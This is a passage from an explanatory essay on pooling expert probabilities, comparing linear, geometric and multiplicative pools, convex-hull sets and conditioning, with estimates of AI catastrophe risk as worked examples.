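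This matters for AI risk because researchers disagree about what kind of catastrophe to expect as well as how likely one is. An analyst using geometric pooling has to decide whether to count extinction and permanent disempowerment as one outcome or two, and that choice can change the estimate of total risk. The linear pool gives 20% however finely the analyst divides the outcomes.

### Losing an independence that everyone accepts

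Suppose an AI developer relies on two safeguards, and two experts agree that the failure of one would tell them nothing about whether the other will fail. The optimist gives each safeguard a 0.2 chance of failing, and the pessimist gives each 0.8. The probability that both fail is therefore 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for the optimist and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for the pessimist. A linear pool with equal weights gives a 0.5 chance that each safeguard fails and a 0.34 chance that both do. Under the pooled probabilities, learning that one safeguard has failed raises the probability that the other will fail from 0.5 to 0.34 / 0.5 = 0.68, even though both experts agree that it should not change.

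That increase makes sense if exactly one of the experts is right and nobody knows which, because the first failure is then evidence that the pessimist is right. But it misrepresents what the panel thinks about the safeguards, since neither expert believes the failures are related.

The geometric pool gives the correct 0.25 here, but only because there are four worlds. Suppose two experts both give each safeguard an independent 0.5 chance of failing, but split the 0.25 chance of a double failure differently according to whether staff notice in time. One expert assigns 0.05 to staff noticing and 0.20 to their not noticing, and the other assigns 0.20 and 0.05. The pooled probability of a double failure is then 21.1%, but it would have to be 22.4% for the failures to be independent.

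Robert Laddaga called the loss of independence a damning defect of averaging, but Lehrer and Wagner (1983) argue in *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue* that it usually doesn't matter. If four racehorses have chances of 1/9, 2/9, 4/9 and 2/9, the event that the first or second horse wins is independent of the event that the second or third wins, since 3/9 × 6/9 = 2/9, the second horse's chance of winning. This independence is an accident of arithmetic that no bettor would care about preserving. Dietrich and List similarly think that a pool should preserve independence only where it reflects how causes work.

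Lehrer and Wagner concede in a note that prior independence can be significant, for instance in repeated trials, and that arithmetic averaging may then produce "puzzling anomalies". Independence is also significant for the two safeguards, because an engineer would rely on it when calculating the risk.

### What the theorems rule out

In 1981, McConway published the central result on linear pooling, as did Lehrer and Wagner in a book. The result applies when there are at least three worlds and the pooling rule must accept every possible combination of probability functions. Such a rule satisfies eventwise dependence and zero preservation if and only if it is a linear pool, with non-negative weights that sum to one and are the same for every event. The result also holds if unanimity replaces zero preservation.

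Wagner (2014), in *Arithmetic Probability Pooling*, gives a short proof. Let X be the list of the experts' probabilities for one world, Y the list for another and 1 − X − Y the list for a third, with zero for any other worlds. If f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the functions that pool these lists, then f₁(X) + f₂(Y) + f₃(1 − X − Y) = 1. Now let every expert move the probability of world 1 to world 2. World 1's pooled value is then zero, by zero preservation, and world 3's is unchanged, so f₂(X + Y) + f₃(1 − X − Y) = 1. Subtracting the first equation gives f₂(X + Y) = f₁(X) + f₂(Y). Setting Y to zero shows that f₁ and f₂ are the same function, so f(X + Y) = f(X) + f(Y) for every pair of worlds. A nonnegative function with this property must be a weighted sum.

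The theorem implies that medians in surveys about AI don't always form a probability function when there are three or more outcomes. The median for an event depends only on the answers about that event, and it preserves zeros, but it isn't a weighted average with fixed weights. Suppose three experts each give 80% to a different outcome and 10% to each of the other two. The median for each outcome is then 10%, so the medians add up to 30%, even though the three outcomes cover every possibility and their probabilities should add up to 100%.

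A panel also cannot give its members more weight on their own subjects, because the resulting probabilities may not sum to 1. Suppose one expert assigns three outcomes probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and another assigns them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. If the panel relies entirely on the first expert for outcome 1 and on the second for outcome 2, the total is 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.4.

The theorem's conclusion depends on its assumptions. With only two worlds, many nonlinear rules meet both conditions, including the geometric pool that gave 1.7% in the two-group example. Without zero preservation, the rule can mix the experts' opinions with a fixed probability function unrelated to them, and some weights can be negative. With three worlds, one of the rules Wagner lists sets each world's pooled probability to (1 − p)/2, where p is a particular expert's probability for that world, so the pooled probability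 falls as p rises. The theorem also assumes that the panel has a probability for every combination of events. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* (2017) drops this assumption, and for some more limited lists of events the pooling function can then be nonlinear.

Wagner adds a result that applies only when both the experts' probabilities and the pooled probability must come from a finite grid, such as whole percentages. With three or more worlds, eventwise dependence then leaves only two options: copy one expert, or give a fixed answer whatever the experts say. Survey respondents do answer in round numbers, but an analyst doesn't have to round the pooled figure and can report the average of 1% and 2% as 1.5%.

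The main result for the geometric pool, from Genest's *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (1984), is that it is the only externally Bayesian rule under certain regularity conditions. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) describes all externally Bayesian rules, including geometric pools whose weights depend on what the experts think, as long as the weights don't change when everyone updates on the same evidence. Dietrich and List regard the extra conditions that exclude such rules as technical and not compelling in themselves. The argument for geometric pooling is therefore less complete than the one for linear pooling, which needs only conditions that a non-mathematician could accept or reject.

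Lehrer and Wagner proved in their 1983 paper that if a rule satisfying eventwise dependence and zero preservation must also preserve agreed independence, it can only be a dictatorship. The result again requires at least three worlds. The rule is already known to be a linear pool, so some expert has a positive weight w. Suppose this expert gives the three worlds probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1/2, while all the others give them 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Every expert then treats "world 1 or 2" as independent of "world 2 or 3". The pool gives these events probabilities 1 − w/2 and 1/2 + w/2, and it gives world 2, where they overlap, 1/2. Independence requires (1 − w/2)(1/2 + w/2) = 1/2, which holds only if w = 0 or w = 1. Since w is positive, this expert must have all the weight. Some readers may find the proof's use of zero probabilities suspicious, but Lehrer and Wagner don't need them when there are four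 or more worlds.

Requiring external Bayesianity causes a similar collapse. Eventwise dependence and unanimity force a linear pool, and by Madansky's result a linear pool is externally Bayesian for all opinions only if one expert has all the weight. Nau (1999), in *The Aggregation of Imprecise Probabilities*, describes this as a choice between respecting unanimity and updating by Bayes' theorem. That description is too strong if unanimity means agreement about everything, because the geometric pool preserves such agreement and is externally Bayesian, although it can lose agreement about a single event.

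### Multiplying instead of averaging

Averages are a poor choice when each expert knows something that the others don't. Dietrich and List propose multiplicative pooling for this case. The pooled probability of a world w is proportional to P₀(w) × P₁(w) × … × Pₙ(w), where P₀ is a fixed "calibrating" function. Take the doctors who are 97% and 96% sure that a dosage is right. If P₀ is the same for right and wrong, the products are 0.97 × 0.96 = 0.9312 and 0.03 × 0.04 = 0.0012, so the pooled probability is 99.9%, higher than either doctor's own.

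The condition behind this rule is individualwise Bayesianity: it should make no difference whether one expert learns something before the panel pools, or the whole panel learns it afterwards. Dietrich and List prove that multiplicative pools are the only rules that meet it, provided that every expert gives every world a positive probability. Shared evidence is another matter, because each expert has already included it and the product counts it once per expert. On a panel of two, a finding that favours catastrophe by five to one would count as twenty-five to one. (Elkin and Pettigrew credit all multiplicative rules with external Bayesianity, but their version of the condition covers only evidence that the experts learn with certainty. Such evidence rules out some worlds and leaves the relative odds of the rest alone, so counting it twice changes nothing.)

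The choice of P₀ can affect the result more than the experts' probabilities do. If all n experts started from the same prior p, P₀ must be proportional to 1/pⁿ⁻¹, so that the prior counts once instead of n times. With a shared prior of 50%, the multiplicative pool of the two-group example is 0.03%, which is lower than even the sceptics' figure because both groups have moved a long way down from 50%. With a shared prior of 1%, the pool is 2.9%. Nobody knows whether the two groups shared a prior or, if they did, what it was.

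### Different purposes, different conditions

Dietrich and List don't see these results as a reason to give up on single pooled probabilities, because different purposes call for different conditions and no one rule needs to meet them all. In choosing conditions, they would ask whether the experts will adopt the pooled opinion as their own or only use it when acting for the group, whether it should represent everyone fairly or track the truth, and how much of their information the experts share. A committee that wants a fair compromise has good reason to insist on eventwise dependence and needn't worry much about the order of updating. External Bayesianity matters more for a group that has already exchanged its evidence and will go on learning together. Elkin and Pettigrew call their own conditions a wish list and find that no linear or multiplicative pool satisfies all of them.

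Choosing a pooling rule by how much information the experts share is a good answer to the theorems, but it is hard to apply to estimates of AI risk. The sceptics and concerned experts in the adversarial collaboration exchanged arguments for eight weeks. That is close to Dietrich and List's case of shared information, which supports using the geometric pool, which gives 1.7%. The 1,321 researchers in the AI Impacts survey answered separately, though they had presumably read many of the same papers. Dietrich and List accept that neither geometric nor multiplicative pooling is right when experts share only part of their information. The more complicated rule they recommend requires knowing which experts share which information, and no survey of AI researchers has collected that.

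The defence also assumes that whoever pools the opinions knows how the result will be used. But a published average has many readers, and one may want a fair summary while another wants a prior to update next year. They need different pooling rules, and neither can recover the original estimates of 0.12% and 20% from the average of 10.1%. If the individual estimates are published, each reader can choose a rule that suits their purpose or keep the estimates as a set. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, Stewart and Ojea Quintana recommend keeping the set to groups that want common ground before they start investigating.

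## Pooling into a set: which conditions it meets and at what price

The theorems about pooling assume that a rule returns a single probability function. Stewart and Ojea Quintana drop that assumption. Their set-valued pool takes the probability functions of n experts and returns the convex hull, which contains every weighted average, or linear pool, of those functions, including the functions themselves. This rule meets eventwise dependence, unanimity and external Bayesianity together, which no single-valued rule can do unless it always returns the same expert's function.

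### Why the hull meets the conditions

Most of the conditions are easy to check. Every member of the hull is a weighted average α₁P₁ + … + αₙPₙ, with non-negative weights that sum to one, and gives an event A the probability α₁P₁(A) + … + αₙPₙ(A). The possible values for A therefore run from the experts' lowest probability for A to their highest, regardless of their opinions about other events, so the hull satisfies the set-valued version of eventwise dependence. It also satisfies marginalisation, because Stewart and Ojea Quintana show that McConway's equivalence between the two conditions holds for set-valued rules. The hull preserves unanimity and zeros because an average of identical functions is the same function, and an average of zeros is zero.

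External Bayesianity takes a little algebra. Let L(w) be the probability of the evidence in world w, and let mᵢ be the sum of Pᵢ(w)L(w) over all worlds, which is the probability that expert i gave to the evidence. The expert's updated function is then Pᵢᴸ(w) = Pᵢ(w)L(w)/mᵢ. If we take a member of the hull with weights αᵢ and update it, we get

(α₁m₁P₁ᴸ + … + αₙmₙPₙᴸ) / (α₁m₁ + … + αₙmₙ).

This is a weighted average of the updated experts, with new weights βᵢ proportional to αᵢmᵢ, so updating any member of the hull gives a member of the updated experts' hull. Conversely, any weights βᵢ can be reached by starting with αᵢ proportional to βᵢ/mᵢ. Updating every member of the hull therefore gives exactly the hull of the updated experts. A linear pool with fixed weights fails the condition because updating changes the weights, but the hull still meets it because it includes every possible choice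 of weights.

In the two-group example, a finding that is five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming moved the linear pool to 35.9% or 28.1%, depending on whether the panel pooled or updated first. The same finding moves the hull from 0.12–20% to 0.60–55.6% in either order. Both of the linear pool's results are in the new range. The member at 10.1% moves to 35.9%, and the one at 7.2% moves to 28.1%.

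The hull also preserves the agreement between the two experts who both gave disaster a 20% chance but split it differently between extinction and a lesser disaster. Every weighted average of their functions keeps the total at exactly 20%, whereas the geometric pool cut it to 9.8%. The probability of each kind of disaster ranges from 1% to 19%. As with the urn, these intervals alone would lose the agreement, since they allow any total from 2% to 38%.

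Dietrich and List justify linear pooling on procedural grounds and geometric pooling on evidential grounds. Stewart and Ojea Quintana conclude that a group that accepts a set of probabilities can have both justifications, but they find it unclear how eventwise dependence makes a procedure fair or how external Bayesianity helps a group track the truth. Their doubt seems right, because a panel can update consistently from a range that was badly wrong to begin with.

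### Private evidence and independence

The hull fails individualwise Bayesianity, the condition that it should not matter whether one expert learns something before pooling or the whole panel learns it afterwards. Suppose two experts both put the risk at 10%, and one of them sees the finding that favours catastrophe by five to one. That expert moves to 35.7%, so the hull of the two opinions runs from 10% to 35.7%. If the panel had pooled first and then updated on the finding, the result would have been the single value 35.7%.

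Stewart and Ojea Quintana call this "a feature and not a bug", because evidence that only one person has is not common ground. This makes sense if the experts are about to meet and can tell each other what they know, but it is a loss for someone who has only the experts' probabilities. For instance, the hull of the two doctors' opinions about the dosage goes no higher than 97%, even if their combined evidence justifies 99.9%.

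When the experts agree that two events are independent, the hull only partly preserves that agreement. In the earlier example of two safeguards, the optimist gives each a 0.2 chance of failing, the pessimist gives each a 0.8 chance, and both regard the failures as independent. In a member of the hull that gives the pessimist weight t, the chance that both safeguards fail is 0.04 + 0.6t. Independence would require this to equal (0.2 + 0.6t)², which happens only when t is 0 or 1. The failures are therefore dependent in every member between the two experts.

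Learning that the first safeguard has failed doesn't change the range of probabilities that the second will fail, which stays at 0.2 to 0.8. Levi calls this confirmational irrelevance, and Stewart and Ojea Quintana prove that the hull preserves it whenever all the experts agree that two events are independent. However, under the member halfway between the experts, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.68, so anyone who calculates with that member alone treats the two failures as connected, even though the experts agree they are independent.

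Elkin and Pettigrew argue that losing independence can cost a group money. To apply their argument to the safeguards, suppose the group adopts the halfway member but still believes the failures are independent. It then has two fair prices for a one-dollar ticket on a double failure: 34 cents from the pooled function, and 25 cents from multiplying 0.5 by 0.5. An opponent buys a ticket on each of the four possible outcomes, always at the lower of the group's two prices. The group collects 25 + 16 + 16 + 25 = 82 cents and has to pay out a dollar whatever happens. It loses only because it uses two sets of prices. If it gave up its belief in independence and used the pooled prices throughout, it would avoid a sure loss, but it would still misreport what both experts think.

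### Agreement before an inquiry and after it

Stewart and Ojea Quintana take their main philosophical argument for the hull from Levi (1985), *Consensus as shared agreement and outcome of inquiry*. People who disagree may decide to investigate together, and to do so they need to identify what they already agree on. If the investigation goes well, they may also agree on the answer at the end. Levi points out that we call both kinds of agreement a consensus, though they are quite different.

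Suppose one engineer believes a bridge is safe and another believes it isn't. To inspect it together, they can keep the beliefs they share and suspend judgement about whether it is safe. Levi thinks a reasoned change of mind always includes this middle step, because anyone who went directly from "safe" to "unsafe" would be deliberately adopting a belief they still considered false. Credences are not true or false in the same way, so suspending judgement between rival credence functions means treating each as permissible to use.

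A single number cannot express this kind of suspended judgment. If the sceptics and the concerned experts all switch to 10.1%, they adopt a new opinion that neither group held and no investigation has supported, rather than returning to something they shared. Levi compares such agreements to those reached by voting, bargaining or conversion. Stewart and Ojea Quintana accept that a group may sometimes want one. Such agreements can be useful, but they are a poor starting point for an inquiry.

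Levi also says that someone else's disagreement is not enough to make you open your mind. This limits how far the argument applies to AI risk. The participants in the adversarial collaboration had agreed to investigate their differences, so a set containing both sides' opinions describes their starting point well. The researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey had made no such agreement. A set built from their answers summarizes what they think, but there is no reason to suppose any of them would accept it as common ground.

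### Bets that no member regrets

*Regret Averse Opinion Aggregation* (Elkin 2021) gives a more practical argument. Suppose a group buys a ticket that pays one dollar if some event happens, and one member thinks the ticket is worth less than the group paid. That member regrets the purchase in advance, by the difference between the price and what they think the ticket is worth. A member has the same kind of regret when the group sells a ticket for less than they think it is worth. Elkin's condition, No Regrets, requires that no member have any such regret when the group buys at its highest buying price or sells at its lowest selling price.

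With a linear pool, the group's buying and selling prices in the two-group example are both 10.1 cents. The sceptics expect to lose almost 10 cents if the group buys, and the concerned experts expect to lose almost 10 cents if it sells. Any single price has this problem when members disagree. A group that uses the hull buys at 0.12 cents or less and sells at 20 cents or more, and all its members are content with either trade. Elkin compares the linear pool to a couple buying a used car that one of them values at $10,000 and the other at $6,000. If they compromise on $8,000, the second partner feels overcharged before anyone has inspected the engine.

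Elkin cites some evidence that groups behave cautiously. In an experiment by Keller, Sarin and Sounderpandian (2007), pairs of people would pay less than individuals for a bet on an urn of unknown composition. At most, this shows how groups behave, which is little evidence of how they should behave.

People can also regret not making a bet. Elkin replies that this regret is of a different kind because it appears only after the outcome is known. That seems wrong, because if the group refuses to pay 1 cent for the ticket, a concerned expert who thinks it is worth 20 cents can work out immediately that the refusal costs 19 cents on average. Once we count this regret too, someone objects at any price between 0.12 and 20 cents, whether the group buys or refuses. No Regrets, which ignores this regret, therefore favours doing nothing. That is reasonable for a couple at a car dealer's but harder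 to defend for precautions against AI catastrophe, since going without them is also a gamble.

### Do the averages belong in the set?

Levi's rationale is in tension with the convex hull, as Stewart and Ojea Quintana acknowledge. If the set is supposed to leave out whatever all the parties reject, it should leave out 10%, which both groups think is wrong. Levi's answer, as mentioned, is that averages are possible resolutions of the conflict and should stay open.

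A result about accuracy gives Levi some support. Suppose we score a credence by its squared distance from the truth, where the truth is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Elkin and Pettigrew report that for any function outside the hull, there is another that every expert expects to score better, but that there is no such alternative for functions inside it. For example, both groups expect 20% to be more accurate than 30%, but there is no credence that both expect to be more accurate than 10%. As Elkin and Pettigrew note, this is a reason to keep functions outside the hull out of the set, but it gives little positive support to the ones inside.

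The hull also leaves out some compromises that someone might propose. When the two experts split their 20% risk of disaster differently, the geometric pool gave 90.2% to no disaster, but every member of the hull gives 80%. Stewart and Ojea Quintana partly answer this objection by considering all the ways of averaging the experts' numbers that treat every event alike and yield a probability function for every possible panel. With three or more outcomes, only weighted arithmetic averages qualify, and the hull contains exactly the results they produce. This should persuade anyone who already accepts eventwise dependence, which supporters of geometric pooling do not.

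In *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013, first published in 1992), Kyburg and Pittarelli argue against including the averages at all. They imagine a die that its maker has biased in one of two ways. Either a 1 has probability 1/12 and a 2 has 3/12, or the reverse, and each of the other numbers has 1/6. The convex hull of these two possibilities includes a fair die, which the maker has ruled out. Elkin, who uses the hull only for mathematical convenience, makes the same point about a coin whose chance of heads is either 0.6 or 0.7.

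Kyburg and Pittarelli also show how someone who bets with an average can lose money in the long run. An agent believes that a coin's chance of heads is somewhere from 0.1 to 0.5 and that the tosses are independent. Averaging the probabilities from the two extremes gives 13% for two heads in a row and 17% for heads followed by tails. The agent therefore buys a ticket for $13 that pays $100 on two heads, and sells a ticket for $25.50 that pays $150 on heads followed by tails. If the real chance of heads is 0.3, the agent loses $10 per round on average. The agent also loses on average if the chance is anywhere else strictly between 0.1 and 0.5, because the averaged probabilities are not those of independent tosses. At exactly 0.1 or 0.5, the bets break even. The argument is good for repeated bets on a coin but hard to apply to an existential catastrophe, which can happen only once.

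Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish (1989) also object that averaging can destroy a preference that everyone shares. This can happen when people differ in their values as well as their probabilities. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, Jasper and Kamal are considering going to a film that might be a nature documentary or a heist movie. Jasper would enjoy only a documentary and is 75% confident that the film is one, while Kamal would enjoy only a heist movie and is 75% confident that it is a heist movie. If a good evening is worth 3, a bad one −5 and staying at home 0, going has an expected value of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 for each of them. But if they average their probabilities to 50%, the expected value of going falls to −1 for both, and they stay at home.

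Levi responded by rejecting the requirement that a compromise preserve every shared preference. That is plausible here, since Jasper and Kamal both want to go only because each thinks the other is wrong about the film. The example also doesn't clearly favor leaving out the averages. If a set lists their two probability functions separately from their two sets of values, someone can still combine Jasper's probabilities with Kamal's values, which makes going look even worse. Preserving the shared preference requires keeping each person's probabilities and values together as a pair. When everyone has the same values, averaging probabilities cannot reverse a preference they all share.

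In the two-group example, neither group holds any of the averages in the hull. But unlike the maker of the die, nobody can guarantee that one of the groups has the right number, so it would be odd to exclude 5% just because no one on a small panel gave it.

Even so, the hull's member at 5% may not resemble anyone who actually gives that estimate. It mixes about three quarters of the sceptics' outlook with one quarter of the concerned experts' outlook on every question at once, including when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future (median 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned experts). It therefore represents someone who is unsure which camp is right. A moderate who puts the risk at 5% because they expect that change around 2150 could have a probability function outside the hull.

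### Conditions that a list meets by doing nothing

An alternative to the hull is a set containing only the experts' own probability functions. Stewart and Ojea Quintana show that this list meets every condition the hull meets and also preserves any independence the experts agree on. The table adds the list and No Regrets to their comparison of pooling rules. Its entries hold when there are at least three worlds and, for the single-valued rules, when at least two experts have nonzero weight.

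| Condition | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Multiplicative pool | Convex hull | Plain list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eventwise dependence | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Marginalisation | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zero preservation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unanimity | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| External Bayesianity | No | Yes | Only for evidence learned with certainty | Yes | Yes |
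| Individualwise Bayesianity | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Agreed irrelevance, for the range as a whole | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agreed independence, in every member | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| No Regrets | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The list meets so many of the conditions because it only collects the experts' probability functions. Updating and dropping detail act on one function at a time, so the result is the same whether the experts do them before or after their functions are listed. Among single-valued rules, only dictatorships met all the earlier conditions, and the list contains the result of every possible dictatorship. Stewart and Ojea Quintana concede that, in a sense, a set-valued pool does not aggregate, but they reply that nobody has shown why a group opinion has to be an average.

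Some of the conditions are so weak that a rule can meet them while ignoring the experts and always returning the set of all probability functions. Under this rule, every uncertain event has a range from 0 to 1, so the rule meets eventwise dependence, marginalisation and agreed irrelevance. It meets No Regrets because the group buys a one-dollar ticket only if it is free and sells one only for a full dollar. If the evidence doesn't completely exclude any world, the rule also meets both conditions on updating, including the one that the hull and the list fail. It fails only unanimity, zero preservation and agreed independence in every member.

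Most of these conditions test whether a rule is consistent, and a rule can be consistent by being uninformative. The result for the hull is less trivial than the one for the list, since it wasn't obvious in advance that every average, once updated, would still be an average of the experts' updated probabilities. Both results show that someone who keeps a set can update it and change its level of detail without introducing errors that the experts didn't make, but they don't show that a set is a better guide to the truth than an average.

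One can also doubt that a good rule should meet all the conditions. Kyburg and Pittarelli describe a man who wants to know whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California and asks two professors he has never met. The first gives New Jersey a probability of 85% and the second 90%. To check their reliability, he also asks whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial, and the second professor is certain that he is. Any rule that satisfies marginalisation must give the same answer about New Jersey whether or not he asks the second question. The hull gives 85–90% in both cases, although most people would stop listening to the second professor.

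### Why the set never narrows as experts join

Nau had objected to pooling by union before Stewart and Ojea Quintana proposed their rule. A union of experts' opinions can never shrink as more experts join, whereas one would expect that a larger panel could at least sometimes give a more precise answer. Taking the intersection is no better, because it may be empty, as it always is when two experts give different exact probabilities. Neither method can give more weight to a better-informed expert.

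Nau was writing about experts who each have a set of probabilities, but the complaint applies equally to the hull. If a thousand more researchers joined the two-group panel and all of them said 5%, the range would still be 0.12% to 20%, while the equal-weight linear pool would move to almost exactly 5%.

Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that pooling is meant to find common ground, which shrinks as the group grows. A group can still narrow its range of probabilities, but it should do so by gathering evidence and updating on it. An average is more precise than the opinions behind it, even though no one has learned anything. Someone who wants to learn from the experts should instead treat their opinions as data, and ask how likely such experts would be to hold those opinions if a catastrophe were coming and if it weren't. Differences in expertise affect those probabilities, and through them the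 answer.

This reply convincingly defends people who are about to start investigating, but it depends on the investigation narrowing the range. The adversarial collaboration, for example, hardly brought the two groups closer. Updating can also temporarily widen a range, as Stewart and Ojea Quintana mention.

The reply is less helpful to a minister who reads a survey without taking part in a joint inquiry. If a thousand people have independently arrived at 5%, that is useful information, and the hull leaves it out. The minister could use it by treating the answers as data, but would then have to judge how reliable AI researchers are on this subject and how far they have all relied on the same arguments. Nau proposes asking each expert for several ranges and for how much of a limited stake they would risk on each one, with more money on the wider ranges. The stakes then serve as weights when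 someone combines the experts' opinions. A larger panel could then produce a sharper result, but each expert would have to provide much more than the single number that most surveys of AI risk have asked for.

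## How a set of probabilities learns: conditioning, dilation and removing members

Stewart and Ojea Quintana's defence of the hull relies on people narrowing their range of probabilities by gathering evidence. The standard method is conditioning, which means updating every member of the set by Bayes' theorem on the same evidence and keeping all the results as the new set. Under the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition, conditioning removes only the members that assigned the evidence zero probability, because Bayes' theorem would require dividing by zero, and it keeps every other member however badly that member predicted the evidence.

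### Shared evidence and the gap between members

As with the hull, a finding that favours catastrophe by five to one moves the two groups to 0.60% and 55.6%. The sceptics start at odds of 1 to 832 and the concerned experts at 1 to 4, which is about 208 times higher. Updating multiplies both odds by five, so the ratio between them stays the same. On the log-odds scale, both groups move up by the same amount and stay 5.3 units apart. Evidence cannot change this gap as long as the two groups agree about how strongly each finding favours catastrophe.

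On the ordinary probability scale, the width of the range does change, and at first it may grow.

| Combined evidence | Sceptics | Concerned experts | Width in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 against catastrophe | 0.024% | 4.8% | 4.7 |
| None | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 |
| 5 to 1 for catastrophe | 0.60% | 55.6% | 55.0 |
| 58 to 1 for | 6.5% | 93.5% | 87.0 |
| 832 to 1 for | 50% | 99.5% | 49.5 |
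| 100,000 to 1 for | 99.2% | 99.996% | 0.8 |

If AI is dangerous, a panel whose members all interpret every warning sign the same way will look more and more divided for quite a while. Reassuring evidence narrows the range immediately, because both groups' probabilities start below one half and move towards zero.

The bottom row illustrates how opinions eventually converge. Theorems by Leonard Savage and by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins show that differences between priors "wash out" in the long run, provided that people agree on which outcomes are possible and relevant evidence keeps arriving. This can happen even if the ratio of 208 never shrinks, because both groups get so close to 0 or 1 that the ratio stops mattering. But Stewart and Nielsen's *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* reports that Teddy Seidenfeld and coauthors have pointed out that the short run is often of more interest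 than the limit. That is certainly true for a catastrophe that can happen only once. Four independent findings of five to one would take the sceptics to 43%, and a fifth to 79%, but five such findings may not arrive in time for anyone to act on them.

The experts may also disagree about what a finding means. If the sceptics think the finding is 20 times as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when one isn't, and the concerned experts think it is twice as likely, the ratio between their odds falls from 208 to 21. If the sceptics think it is irrelevant and the concerned experts think it is five times as likely when a catastrophe is coming, the ratio rises to 1,040. Two people can therefore move further apart after reading the same report, even if both update correctly.

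### Members that never move

A member that assigns catastrophe a probability of exactly 0% stays there, since zero times anything is zero. It leaves the set only if something happens to which it assigned zero probability, such as the catastrophe itself. Members like this can keep the whole range from responding to evidence, which philosophers call belief inertia.

In surveys such as the AI Impacts one, answers of 0% put the lower bound at zero, and no warning sign that those respondents considered possible could raise it. Deleting the zeros after building the convex hull would not help, because the hull also contains averages arbitrarily close to zero. An analyst could replace each 0% with one in a million before building the set. The lower bound would then rise to about five in a million after the five-to-one finding, but it would depend mostly on the analyst's choice of replacement.

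Inertia can occur even when every member learns from evidence. Suppose each member gives a coin an initial probability of heads, *m*, and that this counts for as much as *s* observed tosses. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, the member's probability that the next toss lands heads is (*sm* + *h*) / (*s* + *n*). With *m* = 50% and *s* = 2, a run of 100 heads takes a member to 99%. With *m* = 0.1% and *s* = 1,000,000, the same run only takes it from 0.10% to 0.11%. With enough tosses, every member would get close to the coin's true frequency of heads. But if the set has no upper limit on *s*, some members will have barely moved after any given number of tosses. The philosopher Seamus Bradley shows that the set's range then stays at 0 to 1.

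Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, similarly conclude that, for a broad class of sets, someone who starts with no prior information and conditions every member learns nothing, however strong the data. One remedy is to limit which members the set may contain. If no member can have a stubbornness above 100, 100 heads in a row raise the lower probability to at least 50%. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia is not a problem for a large class of imprecise credences. However, a limit of 100 is already an opinion about the coin, and people often use sets because they don't want to express one.

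According to Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, a range of probabilities can fail to narrow even if it stays away from 0 and 1. A range from 0.1 to 0.9 cannot narrow if no evidence would change the probabilities that the members at its ends assign to the hypothesis. Likewise, an expert at 0.12% would never move if they counted no possible discovery about AI as evidence. A survey that asks only for a probability cannot distinguish that expert from one at 0.12% who would revise their estimate in response to new evidence.

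### An observation that spreads opinion either way

Suppose every member of a panel assigns a 50% probability to A, the event that an unreleased AI model passed a safety test. An anonymous source is about to tell them the result. Let D be the event that the source tells the truth, and assume that a source who lies reports the opposite result. The members' probabilities for D range from 0.1 to 0.9, but they all agree that D is independent of A.

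The source reports a pass if A and D match, meaning that both are true or both are false. For a member who gives D probability *d*, the probability of a match is 0.5*d* + 0.5(1 − *d*) = 0.5. The probability that A is true and the two match is 0.5*d*. Dividing one by the other gives

P(A given a match) = 0.5*d* / 0.5 = *d*,

and in the same way

P(A given no match) = 0.5(1 − *d*) / 0.5 = 1 − *d*.

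Since *d* runs from 0.1 to 0.9, so does 1 − *d*. The panel agreed on exactly 50% before the source reported, but afterwards its probabilities cover everything from 10% to 90%, whichever result the source reports. This is dilation, in which every possible result of an observation gives an event a wider range of probabilities that contains the old range.

Disagreement about D doesn't always cause dilation. If the members' probabilities for D ran from 0.12% to 20%, a reported pass would give A a range of 0.12% to 20%, and a reported failure would give it a range of 80% to 99.88%. Both ranges are wider than the original single value of 50%, but neither contains it. Every member assigns a high probability to the source lying, so the report is quite informative about the test.

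Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published the first systematic study of dilation in 1993, and Pedersen and Wheeler restate its main results in *Demystifying Dilation*. When an observation dilates an event, the event and the observed result must be negatively correlated under the member that gives the event its new lowest probability. This is because the new lowest probability is below everything in the old range, including that member's own earlier probability, so the observation has lowered the event's probability under that member. By the same reasoning, the event and the result must be positively correlated under the member with the new highest probability. If the set is convex, it must also contain a member under which the two are independent. In the example, that member has *d* = 0.5, which makes the source's report uninformative. A range of 0.12% to 20% for D contains no such member,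 so it cannot produce dilation here.

Pedersen and Wheeler also give a more extreme example, due to Peter Walley. You toss a fair coin twice, but how you make the second toss may depend on the first in some unknown way. The second toss might always match the first, or always differ from it. Your probability that the first toss landed heads is 1/2 before you see the second toss and the whole range from 0 to 1 afterward. Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1997), in *Divisive conditioning*, found that in some statistical models dilation persists however much data one collects.

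### Is dilation a fault?

The philosopher Roger White used dilation in 2010 to argue against imprecise credences. In White's example, you have no idea whether some claim is true, but a friend knows. The friend paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, then writes the claim on one side and its negation on the other, with the true one on the heads side. The coin lands with the claim facing up. You now know that it landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so you must give heads and the claim the same credence. If your credence in the claim stays at the range from 0 to 1, your credence in heads must widen from 1/2 to that same range, even though you know the coin is fair. The same thing would have happened if the negation had landed face up. White finds this absurd and concludes that your credence in the claim should not have been a range.

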